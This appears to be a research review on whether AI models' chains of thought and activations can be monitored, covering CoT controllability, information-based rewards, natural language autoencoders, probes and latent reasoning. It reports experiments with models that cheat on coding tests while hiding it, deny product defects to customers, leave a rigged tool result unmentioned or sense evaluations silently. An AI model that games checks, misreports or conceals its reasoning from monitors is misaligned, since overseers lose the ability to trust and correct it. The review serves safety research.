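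The reviewers thought OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern they would otherwise have had about the accident. They put the chance that the grading had taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking goals, or something similarly worrying, at perhaps 3 percent. Even then, a monitor would probably catch harmful actions, because the model's reasoning would probably make them clear. But the model would leave such goals out of its reasoning, which no task required it to state. This is a serious loss for eliciting latent knowledge, because nothing else in the text would show a reader that anything was wrong.

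Anthropic has made similar mistakes. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the company reported that a technical error affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function. An earlier error in Opus 4.6 had exposed a much smaller number, mostly near the end of training. The 8 percent is more than OpenAI's 1.5 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but which company's models changed more also depends on how often the reasoning altered a grader's score and on what the grader checked for.

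Avoiding accidental grading of the reasoning would not be enough to keep it readable. Grading only the outputs can also change how a model reasons, and developers sometimes train new models on text from older ones, which may pass on any habit the older models had of leaving things out. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. A commenter on the review adds that imitating chains of thought could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the original model was easy to monitor.

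### How well models control their reasoning

Controllability is how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning may contain. It matters because a model that can adjust its reasoning could write it for an audience, as it does its answer, rather than use it like scratch paper.

In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a test of how well models can control their written reasoning, described in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to add a certain word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. Thirteen models scored between 0.1 and 15.4 percent. The models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to follow the instruction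 and then kept failing, so misunderstanding the instruction can't explain the low scores.

Models had much more control over their answers than over their reasoning. *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, a summary of the same study, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7 percent of the time in its reasoning and 61.9 percent of the time in its final output. Larger models scored somewhat higher, while scores fell with harder problems, longer reasoning, and reinforcement learning. For one open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, training on mathematics cut the score to less than a tenth of what it had been. OpenAI found the results reassuring but did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

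The GPT-6 Astra system card, which OpenAI published in September, reports how often models follow instructions about their chains of thought. In chains between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instructions 1.7 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and Astra 60.9 percent. Astra's reasoning is therefore about as controllable as Sonnet 4.5's final answers were in the spring, though the mix of tasks and lengths may differ.

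The comparison uses chains of thought of similar length, so the rise can't simply be a result of newer models writing less. The comparison may even understate the difference, because a model that needs less writing will usually reach 1,000 tokens only on harder problems, and in the March study scores were lower on harder problems.

The March results may also have missed a highly controllable model. Cheng reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, controls its reasoning better than any current model. If so, controllability doesn't simply rise with each generation, and how a developer trains its models must matter.

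In OpenAI's November study, Pachocki and colleagues looked for the cause and found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase controllability. The result for reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March finding that it reduced controllability. Both can be true if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training a small model only on mathematics doesn't reward it for following instructions about style while it reasons. Frontier models train on a much wider range of tasks, some of which presumably reward following detailed instructions throughout. If this guess is right, controllability is partly a side effect of training models to follow detailed instructions, which developers want.

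The effect found with model-generated data is harder to avoid because developers rely heavily on such data. The finding also fits the suspicion that models learn a way of reasoning from the texts they imitate.

A high score shows that a model can adjust its reasoning when asked, but not that it does so without being asked. OpenAI calls the test a practical proxy, because an ideal test would use models that had bad aims of their own. Writing in lowercase is also very different from leaving out a fact. Still, one reason for treating the chain of thought as scratch paper was that models seemed unable to control how they wrote it, and that reason is much weaker for the newest models.

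### Ordinary training can make reasoning more informative

Rewarding only the answer sometimes improves the written reasoning too. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tracked this during the training of two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The researchers trained copies of each on mathematics, code, science, instruction following or a mixture, and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They then tested whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning that something, usually a hint, had influenced the answer. They scored this with g-mean², a metric also used in OpenAI's evaluation suite.

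Averaged over the two models, the score rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a fall of 0.04 to a gain of 0.09. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the early figure uses the best score in the first 300 steps, which would usually be above the starting point even if the scores only fluctuated at random. The later figure is measured from that peak, so it tends to look small. But Chen and colleagues at Anthropic saw the same pattern in larger models, as did researchers at OpenAI.

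The choice of training data made a large difference to monitorability. Training on science problems made the 4-billion-parameter model harder to monitor on code and on a test of sandbagging. Instruction-following data helped most consistently. When the researchers added a stage of instruction-following training after the other subjects, the peak score was 0.639 for the larger model and 0.566 for the smaller, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without that stage. The two-stage models trained for 1,200 steps instead of 800, which may account for some of the gain. Better task performance did not reliably come with better monitorability.

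Xiong and colleagues found little sign that the written reasoning became more informative because the models relied on it more. As monitorability rose, the models paid more attention to the prompt and often less to their reasoning when they wrote the answer. Their responses also became more uniform. A model that attends closely to the prompt is presumably more likely to mention a hint in it, so the gains in monitorability may not extend to influences from inside the model.

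The study also found lower monitorability on harder questions. This is consistent with the argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning, because that argument applies only when the model actually solves the question. If a hint gives away the answer, the model can copy it as easily on a hard question as on an easy one.

### Rewarding information about the output

Developers could train directly for readable reasoning. Earlier attempts rewarded models when a monitor successfully predicted what they would do, but the gains were limited and inconsistent. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) use no monitor. They reward a chain of thought for reducing uncertainty about the output, as measured by mutual information. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* had introduced this reward, adding it to others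 during reinforcement learning. The new study uses it alone, in a separate stage after reinforcement learning.

For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for the i-th is

rewardᵢ = (1 ÷ length of oᵢ) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log(average over k of p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))].

The first term measures how likely the output is after its own chain of thought, and the second measures how likely it is after a typical chain of thought for the same prompt. Suppose a model writes four chains of thought about an expense claim and outputs the single token "reject" after the first. If "reject" has a probability of 0.9 after the first and one other, and 0.1 after the remaining two, the average is 0.5 and the reward for the first is log(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.59. If the probability is 0.9 after all four, the reward is log 1, which is zero.

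The full method also caps the reward for the most informative quarter of the texts, so that training concentrates on the rest. It penalizes the model if a given chain of thought leads to different outputs than it would have before. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by giving words meanings that only it could use.

In one test, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks without revealing it in its reasoning. A cheating program passes the tests the model can see but fails others. The table compares the full method with simpler versions:

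| Training | Programs that cheat | Correct programs | Cheating caught by monitor | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Full method | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |
| No cap on the reward | 25.6% | 34.0% | 47.7% | 13.8% |
| No limit on changed outputs | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |

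The reward for length produced reasoning about as long as the full method's, so length alone can't explain the improvement. But the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the cheating that remained. The full method's g-mean² (true positive rate times true negative rate) is about 0.36, lower than the 0.41 without the cap and the 0.44 without the limit. Anwar and colleagues prefer the full method because it gives few false alarms and the most correct programs.

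Much of the gain came from a change in behavior. The researchers distinguish revelation, where a model keeps its behavior and becomes open about it, from replacement, where it both reasons and behaves differently. They had one version of the model write programs from the other version's chains of thought, and found that correct programs increased mainly because of new chains of thought that the old version would also have turned into correct code. This improvement is welcome, but it mostly reflects replacement rather than the model reporting what it had been hiding.

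More open reasoning seems to have played a larger part in another test. A model with 120 billion parameters had learned to deny product defects to customers while writing less openly about it in its reasoning. Training then reduced denials to 24.5 percent of the cases with a defect, from 55.6 percent. The monitor caught 93.1 percent of the remaining denials, up from 39.5 percent before. Some of that increase may have come from training removing the denials that were hardest to spot.

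The method also helped models that nobody had deliberately made less readable. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became better at predicting from unfinished reasoning whether the response would be safe. On one set, one monitor's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe responses) rose from 63.8 to 74.6 percent, although the reasoning became shorter. There is weaker evidence that the reasoning also had more influence on the answer. On graduate-level science questions, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that clearly shifted the answer rose from 41.9 to at most 45.5 percent, well within the margin of error. On the harmful requests, the measured influence did not improve.

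One way to earn this reward would be to state the answer in the reasoning and explain nothing. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by deleting copies of the answer from the text, which hardly changed the results. There is a deeper limit, though, which follows from the objective itself. Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H(O | X) is the uncertainty about the output for someone who has seen only the prompt, and H(O | X, Z) is what remains after reading the chain of thought. If a model rejects a certain expense claim half the time, the first term is one bit. A chain of thought that says a signature is missing and the claim must therefore fail reduces the second term to zero, so it provides the full bit. Adding that the receipt is forged provides nothing more. If K stands for what the model knows about the receipt, eliciting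 that knowledge would require H(K | X, Z) to be zero, and K does not appear in the objective.

Comparing texts for the same prompt adds another gap between what the model knows and what it writes. If the model notices the forgery every time it reads the receipt, that knowledge affects the probabilities equally after all four texts. Mentioning the forgery earns a reward only if the mention makes the model's decision easier to predict.

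The objective can therefore correct written reasoning that misdescribes what the model is about to do. Before training, the programming model often described a general solution and then wrote a program that fitted only the visible tests. After training, its descriptions matched its programs more often. But the agent that scheduled cooling from an out-of-date reading would already score well on this objective, because its calculation predicts its schedule exactly. And if the system guarding the diamond always reported that the diamond was safe, no chain of thought could earn any reward, because the report would already be certain.

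## Translating activations into text

Training can't guarantee that a model writes down everything it knows, so researchers also try to read the rest from its activations. A probe can do this for one question at a time, but someone has to think of the question first. Researchers who don't suspect that a receipt is forged won't train a probe to detect forgery, but an open-ended description of the activations might still mention it.

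### From an activation to a description and back

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, 2026) presents pairs of language models trained to produce such descriptions. Each pair is called a natural language autoencoder (NLA). One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into English, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation. Both start as copies of the model under study.

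1. The researchers run the original model on some text and take its activation h at one token and one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way up.
2. They insert h into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a word. The verbalizer does not see the original text, and writes a few short paragraphs, z.
3. The reconstructor sees only z. It consists of the model's layers up to the one that h came from, and it produces a guess, ĥ.
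4. Training changes both models to bring ĥ closer to h.

The reward for a description is

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²,

the negative of the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. A penalty keeps its writing from drifting too far from where it started.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

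variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the NLA) ÷ (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70 percent of the variance.

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. They first trained both halves of the NLA on these guesses, which brought the fraction of variance explained to 0.3–0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

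The verbalizer is a reporter in the sense of ELK, but no person grades its answers. In the vault example, suppose the predictor's activations contain the fact that a screen is blocking the camera. A description that repeats what a human would believe omits this fact, so the activation reconstructed from it should be less accurate and the verbalizer should earn less reward. This is an advantage over training on human labels, but only if the screen accounts for enough of the activation to noticeably affect the reconstruction. An NLA that explains 70 percent of the variance could still miss the fact people most need, because that fact could be in the other 30 percent.

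### Checking descriptions against other evidence

The correct description of an activation is unknown, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs where they knew some of what the activation should contain. On five such tests, the descriptions became more informative during training for all three Claude models they studied. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent for Opus 4.6 on one set of classification questions. The reconstructor did nearly as well when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, so the two halves of the NLA were probably not using a hidden code.

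Some of the best evidence comes from individual cases that the researchers could check in another way. In one, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the text descriptions of its activations, it had worked out 491 before it used the tool and then relied on that answer. A separate method, which traces how internal features contribute to an output, supported this account. The reply mentioned none of this, so someone who read only the reply would have assumed that the tool returned 491.

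Editing a description can test whether it captures something the model uses. In one experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of an activation from one token of the prompt and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then rebuilt an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activations at that token. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change of the same kind. The result is fragile because small details of the prompt changed the model's behavior, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

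They also used NLAs to look for cases where a model suspected it was being tested but didn't write so. They described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions with Opus 4.6. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never wrote about being tested. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, and pushing the activations towards "this is a test" raised it, as one would expect if the rate tracks what the model believes.

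On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the NLA's descriptions showed less suspicion than the model's own writing. The 50 tokens mostly fell outside the short passage where the model expressed suspicion, and even the descriptions for tokens next to that passage showed none. Descriptions that show no suspicion are therefore weak evidence that the model had none.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) looked for knowledge that a model can't report even when asked. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B blog posts, passages from old books and essays by learners of English, and asked for the blogger's age group, the period of the book or the essayist's native language. Then they gave the same model only descriptions of its activations at four to eight points in the text. With almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, the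 model did better with the descriptions than with the text.

This is close to the goal of ELK, though the model had no reason to hide these facts. The verbalizer may also have drawn some of the conclusions itself from weaker cues in the activations. The test works only for a model that reads the text poorly. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so descriptions could improve its accuracy less.

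### Judges that noticed more than they reported

In July 2026, researchers applied NLAs to three open-weight models, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, that read records of coding agents and judged whether each agent had gamed its task. For example, an agent can game a test that only looks for two phrases in a file by writing those phrases without making the change the user wanted. The researchers compared the judges' direct yes-or-no verdicts with their chains of thought, descriptions of their activations, and a probe.

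The choice of token mattered a lot. At eight evenly spaced points in each record, the descriptions revealed more than the direct verdict in only one of three collections of records. Most described the format of the text at that point, and on one task the descriptions for an agent that cheated and an agent that didn't were nearly the same. The researchers then asked the judge whether the agent had cheated and described the judge's activation at the answer. These descriptions revealed more than the direct verdict on every set of records except one, in which the agents' own commentary was still present. Good positions are also needed because an NLA writes up to about 500 tokens per activation, which makes describing every token of a long record impractical.

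The judges' written reasoning generally revealed more than the descriptions did, and the probe did best overall. The descriptions had an advantage over the judges' direct verdicts, because a simple word-counting classifier trained on labeled examples turned the descriptions into verdicts, and the direct verdicts had no such help. A very small language model without this training did about as well as guessing when it read the descriptions from the eight points, although larger models did better. The comparison between the descriptions and the written reasoning is more reliable because a trained classifier read both. But the activations came from the judges, so the experiment tested what a judge had noticed rather than what the agent knew about its own conduct.

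Using both sources may still work better than using written reasoning alone, because they can fail for different reasons. A judge might notice a suspicious command and not write about it, while a description might come from the wrong token or include an invented detail. Suppose a reader of the written reasoning misses 30 percent of the cheating and a reader of the descriptions misses 50 percent. If their misses are independent, both miss only

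0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15,

or 15 percent. If the descriptions fail in every case that the written reasoning misses, they add nothing. There is also a cost in false alarms. If each reader wrongly flags 5 percent of honest agents, also independently, then flagging an agent whenever either reader does so raises the rate to 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 percent. In the July experiment, the descriptions did catch some cheating that the written reasoning missed, though the reverse was more common.

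### False descriptions that rebuild the activation

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a text can identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. Similarly, a passport number identifies a person without describing them.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a version of this. Let π be any rule that swaps descriptions one for one, for example by exchanging "forged" and "genuine" everywhere. If the verbalizer writes π(z) instead of z, and the reconstructor reverses the swap before it reads, then

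new reconstruction = AR(π⁻¹(π(z))) = AR(z),

where AR is the original reconstructor. Every reconstruction is the same as before, so every score based on reconstruction is the same too, but a person who reads the descriptions now believes the opposite. No reconstruction score can therefore show that a reader will learn the truth.

Training from ordinary English makes such a complete reversal unlikely. The practical danger is that the descriptions stay in English and are mostly wrong. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this by changing the guesses that Claude writes for the first stage of training. They asked for statements related to the text but false, trained one NLA on those and another on normal guesses, and then gave both the usual reinforcement learning:

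| First-stage training | Variance explained at the end | Plausible claims before reinforcement learning | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False guesses | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning removed material that was useless for reconstruction. When Zhang and Turner had Claude end every guess with a call to destroy Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps. But a false claim on the right theme can help reconstruction, so training won't necessarily remove it. Much of the reconstruction may also depend on the description's quote of the last token, which Claude usually got right even when told to make things up.

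These results come from a 7-billion-parameter model and a small training set. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was more accurate. According to figures quoted by Zhang and Turner, 64 percent of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28 percent of those about names and other entities and 24 percent of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes and for claims that recur at several tokens, because these are more often true.

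Studies disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues repeated the training on three open-weight models in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. In the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open-weight models, the source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75 percent of claims.

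That figure is not the share of claims that are false about the activation, since an activation can represent something the source text doesn't support. But many of the errors are clear. For a text that gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description correctly indicated that the text was about a real name but gave three wrong names. The same NLAs were still informative enough that a reader with only the description picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

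Lek and colleagues also show that a true and useful statement can earn no reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly narrows it to left or right still leaves an average of zero, so the best single guess is no closer than before. They therefore replaced the reconstructor with one that models the whole range of activations a description allows. This kept most of the gain in information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

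To measure what a reader can learn, Denamganaï wrote short true accounts of about 95 conversations and up to eight near copies of each, with one or two claims changed. A language model then had to pick out the true account. The score is the share of false accounts that the true one beats, and the floor is the score when the evidence comes from a different conversation:

gain = (score − floor) ÷ (1 − floor).

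Descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations raised the score from a floor of 0.563 to 0.615, which is 12 percent of the possible improvement over the floor. For Gemma-3-12B, the figure was about 25 percent. Using the transcript instead of the descriptions gave between 92 and 100 percent. The descriptions were good enough to distinguish one conversation from another, but not a true account from a slightly false one.

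The verbalizer may not account for all of this. Each description came from a single activation near the end of the conversation, which may not have contained such details. A probe on the same activation did little better.

### From questions people can check to questions they can't

One remedy is to reward true claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final stage of training in which Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the text and its likely continuations. This substantially reduced false claims, but when they used such a reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The final stage also has a limit, as one would expect from ELK, because Claude was instructed to ignore claims it could not check, including claims about the model's inner state. People need an NLA for those claims, so accuracy has to carry over to them from claims that someone can check.

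Mallen, Brumley and colleagues set up the standard test of this kind of carry-over for probes in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). They trained 96 "quirky" models, one for each combination of eight base models and 12 sets of questions. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, the model judges whether a sum is right, and Bob's mistake is to add one to the first digit of the answer. With Bob in the prompt, the model therefore accepts 69 as the answer to 24 + 35, instead of 59.

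The hardest version of the test trains a probe only on Alice's easy questions and applies it to Bob's hard ones. This imitates a situation where people can check answers only to easy questions and the model starts to give false answers to hard ones. A probe could fit the training data by detecting the correct answer, like the direct translator, or by detecting what the model is about to output. These agree when Alice is in the prompt but disagree when Bob is.

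Mallen and colleagues measure how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behavior the probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUC of the probe − AUC of the floor) ÷ (AUC of the ceiling − AUC of the floor).

The floor is a probe trained on Bob's labels, and the ceiling is one trained on the correct labels with Alice in the prompt. On the hard questions, their AUCs averaged 0.53 and 0.87. The best method recovered 75 percent of the gap, for an AUC of a little under 0.8. It recovered 89 percent when the questions did not also get harder. The probes worked best in the middle layers and became less predictable in later ones. Two methods that need no labels recovered only 15 and 36 percent when trained on all the questions.

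This is encouraging evidence that training can produce the direct translator even when the data don't favor it. But the quirky models are an easy case. Their mistakes followed simple rules, and their training included correct answers to hard questions under Alice's name, so the truth was available in a clean form. Nobody could have supplied those answers for a model that people don't trust.

Newer results are mixed. The probes in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* failed a similar test because they did not carry over to arguments that had fooled the model. Denamganaï had more success with hints. Two models answered multiple-choice questions without writing any reasoning, and every prompt contained a hint that pointed to the answer the model gave. A separate run without the hint showed whether the hint had changed the answer or the model would have given it anyway. The transcripts look alike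 in both cases, but a linear probe could distinguish them using the activation just before the answer.

The probe may have detected that the hint contradicted the answer the model was inclined to give. Even that would be close to a record of the hint's influence, because the model went on to give the hinted answer. The hint experiments with written reasoning lacked this kind of evidence. The information was in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little of its effect from them.

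Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and neither longer training nor activations from more layers improved the result. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. The probe's success is evidence against this, but the two experiments used different models and took activations from different positions. Bazzani and Mossing described the activation at the hint, before the model answered.

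### Reasoning in hidden states

These methods will matter more if models stop writing out their reasoning. Some experimental designs go further than recurrent depth and feed the model's final list of numbers back in as the next input instead of writing a token. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two such designs, Coconut and CODI, in versions of the small model GPT-2 that take six hidden steps before answering.

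The researchers first tested whether the hidden steps mattered by making the models answer early. On two sets of logic questions, the models could often give the same answers with no hidden steps. On the harder set, Coconut was right 98 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for a model that reasoned in text and 76 percent for one that answered at once. This advantage may come from how Coconut was trained rather than from what it computes in the hidden steps.

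Arithmetic depended more on the hidden steps, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to decode them. They applied the model's normal output stage to each hidden step and looked at the most likely tokens. In one question, someone spends 10 minutes on each of three crosswords and 5 minutes on each of eight sudokus, and the model must find the total time. The expected solution is 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70, and all three results appeared among the decoded tokens. Across the test set, they recovered an expected solution for 71 to 93 percent of the questions the models answered correctly, but only 24 to 36 percent of those the models got wrong.

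These hidden steps are more readable than one might expect, but the method looks for a solution that the researchers already have. If a model reaches a wrong answer by an unexpected route, they have no reference to compare with, and the decoded numbers are hard to interpret. Decoding is therefore most reliable on problems with known solutions, where people need it least. Both designs also learn from models that reason in text, which probably encourages hidden steps that resemble written ones. The hidden steps of a large model trained in another way might not resemble written ones at all.

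Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, tracked what happens as a model moves from written steps to hidden ones. They used logic questions that give a network of statements such as "every A is a B" and ask which of two categories something belongs to. For 405 questions, they changed the statements so that the other category became correct. Then they measured

responsiveness = share of originally correct answers that change to the new correct answer.

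A model that follows the chain of statements should switch. One that relies on a shortcut may not.

Coconut's training starts with written steps and replaces another with a hidden step every five passes through the data. During the stages with two and three hidden steps, accuracy rose from 72.8 to 90.6 percent while responsiveness fell from 69.5 to 28.3 percent. Anyone looking only at accuracy would have concluded that the model was getting better at reasoning. CODI, which uses all six hidden steps from the start, was barely responsive at any point.

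The loss of responsiveness seems to come from the switch to hidden steps. When Jin and colleagues delayed the third hidden step by six passes, responsiveness stayed level until they introduced it, then fell immediately. The fall was largest for questions that need exactly three steps, whose reasoning had just become fully hidden. The model was still 97 percent accurate when an edit left the correct answer unchanged, so edits in general did not disrupt it.

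The pattern may not hold for every task. On grade-school math problems with two answer options, replacing the hidden steps with noise changed fewer answers as training went on, but it changed more answers when a separately trained model had to produce the number itself. Having only two options may make shortcuts easier, but the models also differed in other ways. All the models in the study had about a billion parameters or fewer.

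Jin and colleagues recovered some of the lost responsiveness on the logic questions. In one version, they trained each hidden step to predict the start of the concept in the written step it replaced, and kept some examples with written steps in the training data. With fully hidden reasoning, accuracy reached 96 percent and responsiveness 28 percent, compared with 10 percent after standard training. Responsiveness rose to 56 percent when the same model wrote its later steps as text, and was 72.5 percent for a model that wrote out all its steps.
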